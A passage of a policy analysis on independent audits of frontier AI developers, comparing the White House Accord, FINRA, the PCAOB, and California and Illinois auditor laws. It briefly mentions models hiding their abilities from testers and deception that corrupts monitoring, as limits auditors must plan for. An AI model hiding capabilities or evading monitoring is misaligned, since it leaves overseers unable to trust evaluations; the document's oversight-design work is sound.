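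The published milestones also set no qualifications for auditors, no minimum period of access, and no rules for who receives the audit report or what happens if the findings are bad. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a large consulting firm for a few weeks. The Standards Authority intends to certify auditors, which could eventually fill some of these gaps, but the companies will probably have hired theirs before it opens.

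Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the Accord as nonbinding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may still be able to enforce parts of it, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated a broken public promise as a possible deception. After Facebook misled users about privacy, it accepted an FTC order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

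A similar case against an AI developer is easiest to imagine over a plain factual claim. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a good case, provided the claim mattered to customers. A promise to "aim" to convene a committee is much harder to break, and the FTC would also have to explain why customers relied on a commitment made to the president. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it.

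The FTC could therefore punish some lies about the Accord, but it could not use a deception case to write the missing audit standard. A company could also protect itself by promising less. The head of the FTC helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a lawsuit would expose a failure in a programme he supervises.

### FINRA without the SEC

FINRA's discipline depends heavily on federal law. Without such a law, the Standards Authority would be left with roughly the following:

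| FINRA's strength | Where it comes from | What a purely private authority would have |
|---|---|---|
| Firms cannot avoid membership | The Securities Exchange Act | Developers may stay out or leave |
| Rules bind every member | SEC approval, after public comment | A contract among members |
| Examiners can demand records and testimony | FINRA rules, approved by the SEC | Whatever access members agree to |
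| Expulsion can end a firm's business | The legal duty to belong | Loss of a certificate, and bad publicity |
| Someone can correct FINRA itself | SEC inspections and appeals; the courts | The board, and lawsuits over the contract |

Members could agree by contract to fines, minimum access for testers and a notice period before anyone leaves, and a court could enforce these terms. The contract could also let auditors publish without the developer's permission. Such terms would improve on OpenAI's 2025 contracts with its testers.

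Private rules can be harsh when the people who write them control something others need. Payment card companies make shops follow a common data-security standard, and a shop that ignores it risks losing the ability to take cards. The Standards Authority controls nothing comparable yet. Large customers or insurers might come to insist on its certificate, but a developer that lost the certificate could still sell to everyone else.

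The hardest case for the Authority would be a founding member whose model failed a test shortly before a valuable launch. A broker cannot leave FINRA and keep trading with the public, but an AI developer could resign from the Authority, publish its objections to the test and release the model. The other members might do nothing because they need its money or expect to fail a test themselves.

The government layer does not need to be large. The regulator could approve the Authority's main rules, inspect it, hear appeals and require developers to join, while the Authority employed the testers. Bills in Congress might provide some of this. Tam wrote in *United States* in November that several bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, incident reports or evaluations before deployment, but none had become law.

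### Speed, money and expertise

SEC approval takes time, even for an uncontroversial rule. On 9 May 2024, the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small American exchange, proposed to move to a new trading platform. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Designation* (2024) records that the SEC published the proposal on 28 May and received no comments, yet gave itself longer to decide on 11 July. If a regulator took that long over each of the quarterly updates that Hassabis wants, some tests would be out of date by the time they were approved.

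This is a reason to limit what the regulator approves. The same exchange filed a change to its fees on 22 January 2026, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2026) announced six days later that it was already in effect. An AI regulator could similarly approve the method for choosing tests, the minimum time for them and the consequences of failure, but let the standards body replace individual questions without permission.

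Industry money would also ease recruitment problems like those the EU's AI Office has had. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with Accenture to expand independent AI assessment. That averages at least $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISSI's budget. A levy on the largest developers could pay for a serious testing body without much effect on their finances.

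Some supporters of independent standards worry more about politicians than about companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. CAISI's recent history partly supports his view, and a private body with its own income would be harder to silence. But the Authority's founders depend on the government for things such as contracts and permits, so officials could still pressure them privately.

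### Capture, smaller rivals and antitrust

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), shows how self-regulation can fail even under a government regulator. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the NASD for failing to police its market. The association agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

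The law made the SEC responsible for overseeing the NASD, so it could investigate. Nobody would have that duty towards a private Standards Authority, and the founders' influence would be more concentrated than the dealers' was. If three companies shared the costs equally and one left, the budget would fall by a third. An independent majority on the board would help, as would an endowment or fees that members paid several years in advance, but the founders would have to agree to any of these measures.

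Smaller developers are already suspicious. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he wanted guardrails too, and that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the body's founders, which gives him a stake in the dispute, but anyone left out of the drafting would have reason to ask the same questions.

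The founders also face growing competition from models that customers can download and run themselves, often at lower cost. A September report by Mozilla estimated that the best of these were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, told the publication he thought many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine, and also pointed out how exposed their business was to cheaper rivals.

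A test for dangerous biological knowledge may be sensible and still cost a small company far more, relative to its income, than it costs Google. The choice of benchmarks also determines who needs a review. 李 reports that the planners did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, though their models could come within the rules later. This spares them the cost at first but may leave them without a vote when the founders set the threshold. FINRA reserves seats for small firms, and Hassabis's plan for open-source representatives would do something similar.

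Competitors who write rules together also risk breaking antitrust law. In 1980, a maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, and others in the steel industry packed a standards meeting with 230 new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. A judge might take a similar view if closed-model developers voted for a test that open models could not pass, unless good technical evidence supported the test.

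Government supervision can give a self-regulatory body some protection from antitrust claims. In a 1963 case, the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without giving him a hearing or an explanation. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In later cases, where the SEC closely supervised the conduct, the Court found that securities law displaced antitrust law. A private AI body without such supervision would be more exposed to antitrust claims if it expelled a developer or told members not to deal with one.

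The coordinated slowdown is the part of Hassabis's proposal most exposed to an antitrust challenge. Rivals who agree to delay their products are restricting supply, even if they do so to prevent a disaster, and courts do not readily accept public safety as a defence for an agreement not to compete. Common test methods carry much less risk, particularly if other companies can help write them and anyone can read them. Congress could authorise a supervised slowdown, but without that authorisation, three companies would be unwise to rely on their good intentions as a defence.

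Many advocacy groups oppose letting developers set the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies", with mandatory, independent audits. The government would have the final say on the standard, as the SEC does on FINRA's rules, but industry could still pay fees and give technical advice.

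### A stock exchange proposes its own AI rules

Stock exchanges are also SROs, and they offer a different route that already includes government oversight, because they file their rules with the SEC. On 1 December 2026, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced LTSE's proposals for an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and for public reports on them.

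The entrepreneur Eric Ries conceived LTSE, which describes itself as the only exchange with SEC-approved listing standards that codify long-term principles. In 2019 it filed a rule that would require listed companies to develop and publish certain long-term policies, according to the SEC's *Comments on Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc. (LTSE) Rulemaking*. The AI proposal is similar but would go further by adding a regular outside check.

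Once the SEC publishes the filing, critics and rivals can comment. The SEC must normally approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings within 45 days of publication, though it can extend that period. If the SEC approves the rule, LTSE could ultimately remove a company that did not comply. The Standards Authority's plan has no public comment period that binds the founders and no final decision by a regulator.

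But an exchange's listing rules apply only to the companies that list there, and LTSE has few. Anthropic held an event at Nasdaq's studio in November ahead of its planned share sale, which suggests it will list on the larger exchange. The SEC would also judge the proposal mainly as a rule for investors. A company could tell its shareholders honestly that its models might cause a catastrophe and keep building them.

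The same rule would matter far more at Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are listed. But exchanges compete for listings, so Nasdaq has little reason to impose an extra examination that the New York Stock Exchange does not. Congress solved a similar problem in 2002 by telling the SEC to make all exchanges require independent audit committees.

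## State laws on private verifiers in California and Illinois

No public body would oversee the Standards Authority. Legislators in California and Illinois also want private organisations to check AI developers, but under state law. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California will recognise and register auditors, but it does not yet require any developer to use one.

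### Regulatory markets

California's approach grew out of regulatory markets, which Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a ceiling on the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. These regulators would compete for clients and choose their own methods, but could lose their licences if they failed to deliver the outcomes.

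Legislators can decide how much danger the public should tolerate, but few of them know how to test a model. A private regulator can pay market salaries and has a reason to invent better tests, because better tests may attract clients.

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, has promoted a softer version that relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check developers under a government scheme. The policy analyst Keller Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers would opt in, and that certification would partly protect them from certain kinds of liability. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could penalise a client without losing its business. Fathom's proposal has no such penalties, so an IVO's main sanction would be to refuse a certificate, which would probably mean losing the client's income.

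Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). One early draft would have let a developer defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that a verifier had certified its model. A later draft would only have required courts to presume, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed this protection before passing the bill.

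### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes. Under SB 813 it will designate IVOs, and under AB 1405 it will keep a register of AI auditors. The enacted texts, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), differ as follows:

| | SB 813: designated IVOs | AB 1405: registered auditors |
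|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Auditors that the agency judges to be expert in assessing AI risks | Auditors that supply the required information and pay an annual fee |
| Statutory deadline | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
| Payment by the client | Allowed at market rates, but never dependent on the result | Reasonable payment allowed |
| Independence | The agency must consider whether the IVO depends on the client for operations or management, and how it handles conflicts | Auditors may not have interests likely to impair their independence, or audit their own work |
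| Reports | The agency and legislature get a yearly account of the IVO's methods and any changes in its funding | The client gets the audit report |
| Loss of status | The agency must write procedures that consider breaches of standards, false statements, conflicts, poor records and security lapses | Any violation is a ground for removal, after notice and a chance to correct or contest it |

Neither law requires AI developers to hire a private verifier. Under California's AB 1405, from 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law must first register. The agency issues registration numbers without examining auditors' competence, and its website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

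SB 813 has only a small effect on liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so a plaintiff can argue that the audit was superficial. Failing to meet one of the scheme's standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

The laws regulate who may audit in much more detail than what an audit must contain. An organisation that applies to become an IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is good enough. Working groups will advise the agency on its criteria, and must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Two IVOs could test the same model for the same danger in different ways and both keep their designation. The agency also does not have to set an acceptable level of risk, although that is the government's first job in a regulatory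 market.

Under AB 1405, auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. Few such standards exist for frontier models, so much will depend on the auditor's own procedure. The auditor must file this procedure with the state but may redact trade secrets. The agency can add professional rules, such as for independence and competence.

California therefore has an owner for the rules on admitting auditors, but it leaves the content of the tests largely to the market. An earlier draft of the law, described in a California State Assembly analysis, included a state commission that the final law omits. The commission would have written two sets of audit standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety.

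### Conflicts of interest under the register

AB 1405 deals sensibly with some common conflicts of interest. An auditing firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the past 12 months, that person worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The firm also may not punish employees for reporting its violations to the state. A junior auditor who sees a colleague drop an awkward finding can report it to an agency with the power to investigate.

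Moving from an auditor to a client is easier. People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the client during the audit, but they can start the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. AI companies pay far more than most evaluators, so an auditor may hesitate to offend a future employer. But a long ban might have discouraged scarce specialists from becoming auditors.

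The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its rules on reports and independence. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the AI agency, investigates complaints against them. The profession has well-developed rules on independence, but the board has no particular experience in judging whether someone has tested an AI model properly.

Every registered auditor must also tell the client what it could not assess and where its access fell short. Transluce had to negotiate for the right to report such gaps at OpenAI. In California, however, the audit report goes to the client, which already knows what it withheld from the auditor. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, but the auditor must keep it for ten years, and the agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint.

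What an audit can find also depends on the law it checks against. California's main law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, lets companies design their own methods of managing risk but requires them to disclose those methods. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with government bodies able to verify what companies claim. An auditor could use SB 53 to show that a company had broken a promise, but would have less basis for objecting if the promise itself was too modest.

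### The November recommendations

Less than two weeks after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

In the order, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether frontier developers should have to admit an IVO to their laboratories for regular audits, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. He also asked whether somebody should verify the safety documents that developers file under state law, using standards that an IVO considered adequate.

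In November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that its Government Operations Agency prepared with the state's emergency office and outside experts. The four advisers included Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden. According to the governor's summary, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state should set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

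This would give California an owner for the rules, which its current laws lack. The executive order had raised the possibility that IVOs would decide which standards were adequate. Under the recommendations, the state would set the standards and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, adds that IVOs would assess models continuously, get sufficient access and give regulators their unredacted findings.

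Neither the governor's summary nor the list in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* includes a duty to embed IVOs in laboratories. Continuous assessment might require them to work on site, particularly if developers refuse to let sensitive material leave the building. But IVOs could also do much of this work through a secure remote connection, so legislators would need to specify what access they want.

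The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors rather than letting developers hire their own. Rif Saurous, a METR employee speaking about his own line of work, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. Bauer-Kahan had reported similar remarks second-hand.

One of the experts' funding ideas, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, could undermine the rest. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, but if developers still chose their auditors, it would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a short one. A levy on developers' revenue could raise the same money without this drawback.

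State officials could respond to an alarming audit finding by ordering a model's immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

These proposals all need legislation, which lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the part of his statement that CalMatters quotes does not mention auditors. Anthropic said the report had helped the discussion of independent evaluation, but the remarks CalMatters published do not endorse particular proposals.

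### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two months before California's laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are developers that have used, or begun using, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify.

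The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. This section requires each developer to publish a framework that describes how it defines dangerous abilities, tests for them, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally. The developer must follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it does not. A company that misses a voluntary safety commitment now may face only criticism, but from 2028 the Illinois attorney general could sue over a similar failure.

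As in the EU, developers set their own thresholds, so a cautious company that missed a strict target could get a worse audit result than a careless company that met all its easy targets. The Act also lets companies change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

The Act sets three main conditions for auditors:

- They must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety.
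- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

No public body approves or registers the verifiers. The developer initially decides whether a candidate meets the conditions, as it does under the EU's Code of Practice. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists as contractors.

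The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established body of rules on planning, evidence and professional judgement. These rules would help with an AI audit, but they do not specify how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough, or how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. The Act does not assign any body to write rules on these questions.

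Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can require them to read it on company premises and forbid notes or copies. A small team would struggle to check a complicated technical argument from memory.

The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Both can ask to see the report, but the developer can still redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. Illinois officials would therefore see less than California's experts want their state's regulators to see.

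The public would at least learn who carried out the audit, how they did it, what conflicts of interest they had and how they managed them, subject to the redactions. AB 1405 guarantees the public none of this. Other evaluators could criticise a poor method, and a few years of published reports might produce the best practices that the Act presupposes.

The penalties are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to need an audit, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3% of worldwide turnover. The emergency agency's funding is more secure, because large developers must share the costs of administering the state law. That money could pay for technical staff, but the state law does not require those staff to check the quality of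 an audit.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. It had not become law by November.

The bill's principle of third-party evaluation is less specific than the Illinois law, which sets the revenue threshold, audit frequency and penalties. Neither settles who approves the auditors or who writes the standard they apply.

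If Congress passes a federal audit requirement, Illinois may let developers follow it instead. The state's emergency agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute, but only if it requires independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A company that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would also violate Illinois law. The voluntary White House Accord probably would not qualify.

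### Would competing verifiers cut corners?

Freedman argued in the publication Transformer that IVOs working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Private specialists would establish how risky a model was, and the government would still decide how much risk to accept. CAISSI's retreat from publishing lends some support to this argument.

In a reply to Freedman, Scholl expects verifiers to apply the government's minimum rules and compete on speed and cost, because a developer that dislikes a strict verifier can hire an easier one, much as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008. He doubts customers would correct this. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they do not want it to burn down, but the buyer of an AI product would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Some buyers might even take a lenient verifier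 as a sign that the developer had concentrated on useful features.

In Freedman's model, the government can discipline a lax verifier by revoking its licence. This works best for frequent harms, because officials would notice if one verifier's clients had twice as many data leaks as everyone else's. But a catastrophe may never happen even under a careless verifier, and if one does, revoking the licence will not help the victims. So officials would have to judge the verifier by the quality of its work, perhaps by getting a second team to repeat some of its tests, which neither state requires.

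California's enacted law gives developers less reason to look for a lenient IVO than the scheme Scholl criticised. A certificate doesn't give them immunity, and a court can hear evidence that the audit was poor. Hiring an IVO is also voluntary, so developers have little reason to buy a worthless audit just to comply. For the same reasons, IVOs may have few clients unless insurers or large customers start asking for their reports.

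Scholl's objection applies more strongly to Illinois, where large developers must buy an audit and may choose the auditor. Both states forbid payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has an incentive to be lenient. Illinois does not license auditors, and the Act's penalties apply to the developer. The main restraint on a lenient auditor is the published report, which could damage its reputation if other specialists found the work weak.

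Freedman's insulation from politics is also incomplete. When deciding whether to end an IVO's designation, California's agency must consider any conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. Officials need such a ground to remove bad verifiers, but a future governor could also use it against a verifier whose findings were inconvenient. AB 1405 guarantees auditors notice and a chance to respond before removal, but SB 813 lets the agency decide whether IVOs get the same protection.

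Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the easiest verifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the reward for inventing better tests, which is a large part of the case for a market. A state could instead assign more work to verifiers that found serious faults others had missed, and less to those whose results could not be reproduced. Verifiers would still compete, but for the approval of the state rather than of the companies they examine.

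Hadfield helped invent regulatory markets, yet advised on a report that asks California to consider assigning auditors. If the state assigned them, it would need officials who could recognise a good test, like those who oversee the red-teaming of European banks. Without such officials, it would probably judge verifiers on price and punctuality, as Scholl expects developers to do.

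## A regulator of auditors: the PCAOB model and the proposed clearinghouse

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) routinely inspects the work of auditors of American listed companies. Neither California nor Illinois plans to do the same for AI auditors, but some researchers want a similar body for AI. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and stop developers from choosing their own auditors, a restriction Congress never imposed on listed companies.

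### From Enron to the PCAOB

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, both after huge accounting frauds. Arthur Andersen audited both. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of money if it upset its client. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice for destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its business.

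The accounting profession largely policed itself until Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation. Unlike FINRA, the board does not answer to the firms it regulates. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The board writes the standards for planning an audit, gathering evidence and recording the work. Its inspectors select some finished audits and read the files. They annually visit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and visit other firms with listed clients at least once every three years. In 2024 they inspected 232 firms and 930 audits, according to an article by Christina Ho, a former board member, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

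The PCAOB can fine a firm, bar an accountant or cancel a registration, subject to appeal to the SEC. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after staff cheated on internal training exams and the firm misled investigators.

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on more than 8,400 public companies. Its 2027 budget is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), 35 times what CAISSI receives in a year.

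A listed company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act gave that choice to a committee of independent directors instead of managers, stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to audit clients, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over to another partner after five years. The PCAOB's job is to make careless or dishonest work riskier for auditors.

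### Changes of course

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards. Congress had allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010 because it left the president with too little control over the board.

Soyoung Ho's *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chair, pushed out Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair. On 30 January 2026 the SEC named four new members. CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) notes that one of the members they replaced, Anthony Thompson, had a term that ran until October 2027. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the four largest firms that the board inspects.

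An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026), says the SEC replaced the entire board, although George Botic, who had been acting chair, stayed on as a member. The article complains more broadly that this was the third leadership overhaul in less than ten years, and that audit firms struggle to plan when priorities change so often.

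In 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard for how audit firms check the quality of their own work. In June 2026 its new board proposed dropping several of the standard's requirements, including one that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board voted to ease the standard in September (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November, six weeks before the standard was due to take effect (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

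Logothetis also wants inspectors to look more at firms' quality-control systems. Christina Ho has recommended this as a way to inspect fewer individual audits. It could be efficient, but it makes the quality-control standard more important just as the board has relaxed it. In August the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

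The PCAOB's budget rose by 40% between 2022 and 2025, then fell by 9% for 2026. Bloomberg Government describes a cut of nearly 10% to the inspection budget, but Christina Ho, who was on the board when it adopted the budget, gives 9% as the cut to the whole budget. A levy gives a regulator a reliable source of money, but the SEC still decides how much the PCAOB may spend.

### Does the PCAOB improve audits?

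Christina Ho mainly criticizes inspectors for checking paperwork. She writes that they record a deficiency if an auditor cannot prove that it followed a required procedure, even if its conclusion about the accounts was right. Inspectors have found more deficiencies while fewer companies have had to correct their published accounts. She also calculates that about 27% of enforcement orders between January 2022 and March 2025 concerned minor breaches, such as late forms.

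The falling number of corrections is ambiguous evidence, because audits may have improved partly out of firms' fear of an inspection, and some errors may never come to light. Her complaint that only two of the five members are accountants is an objection to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which fixed that number to keep the profession from controlling its regulator. But her point about paperwork is serious for AI, where nothing like a corrected set of accounts would show that an auditor had missed a danger.

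In *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, Soyoung Ho (2026) wants Congress to fold the PCAOB into the SEC within three years, which would subject its spending to congressional appropriations and its rules to the procedures that bind federal agencies. Ho notes that an attempt in Congress to abolish the separate board failed in 2025. The merger would make it clearer who was responsible for the board's decisions, but would do little to make them more consistent, since the SEC's leadership changes with the president.

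The PCAOB's enforcement powers have survived a recent legal challenge. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in Washington ruled for the board in a case that arose from its disciplinary proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). A body that fined AI auditors could face similar lawsuits.

*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that in November the PCAOB split its enforcement staff into five units, including one called the Super Intelligence Unit. The PCAOB has no authority over safety audits of AI models, despite the unit's name.

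### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit that would do for AI auditors roughly what the PCAOB does for accountants. It would set baseline standards, accredit auditors, examine their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation after serious violations. A government would have the final say on the standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than a government can.

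They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the body's board members, so that no single government could capture it. That would have protected the PCAOB from a sudden change like the one in January. But it is hard to imagine the US government accepting this arrangement if the body could decide who may audit American AI companies.

Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier AI. The Decoder reported that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

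The oversight body would also refine the proposal's four levels of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the January 2026 version they look like this:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, from the outside; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
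| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

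The costs are loose estimates. The proposal recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggested AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

A company that hires an "external auditor" under the White House Accord could buy an AAL-1 audit, and many readers would assume it was closer to AAL-3. A compulsory label showing the audit's level would prevent this. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would be hard to label, because the interviews and data on computing power resemble AAL-2, but METR examined only one question.

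At AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. AAL-3 drops most of that trust and requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit and an oversight body to receive the unredacted reports. The PCAOB model meets only the oversight requirement, because listed companies pay their own auditors.

### Audit standards boards

A regulator of auditors needs a standard to hold them to. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI standards, which set out what a system or its seller must do, from audit standards, which set out how an auditor should check. They think the current rush to publish standards is harmful because the resulting standards are inconsistent and soon out of date. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the audit standards and consult people affected by AI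 as well as the companies.

Such a board could write the audit standards that the Illinois law assumes already exist. Setting standards does not necessarily mean regulating, as Manheim and colleagues point out, so a board could begin before any legislature agrees on penalties. The idea has attracted some political interest. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind California's law on verifiers, has called on countries and leading AI companies to create standards committees, Jefferson Public Radio reported, and nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations.

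Without inspections, though, a standards board would depend on the good will of auditors and of the developers that hire them.

### What a strict auditor stands to lose

The hope of further contracts tends to sway an auditor more when it has few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are not many more than five frontier AI developers, and an auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

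The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and can either report it or play it down. The client brings in $300,000 of profit a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the work for another five years. A strict report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 5 × $300,000, or $750,000. Playing down the fault also saves $100,000 in further investigation. If a regulator exposes the auditor, fines and lost business will cost it $5 million, but the chance of exposure is only 5%, so the expected penalty is $250,000.

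An auditor that cared only about money would be lax whenever:

(extra chance of losing the client × future profit) + work saved > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If a third party assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee, the client could not take its business elsewhere, and the $750,000 would disappear from the sum:

| Arrangement | Gain from being lax | Expected penalty | Better for the auditor |
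|---|---|---|---|
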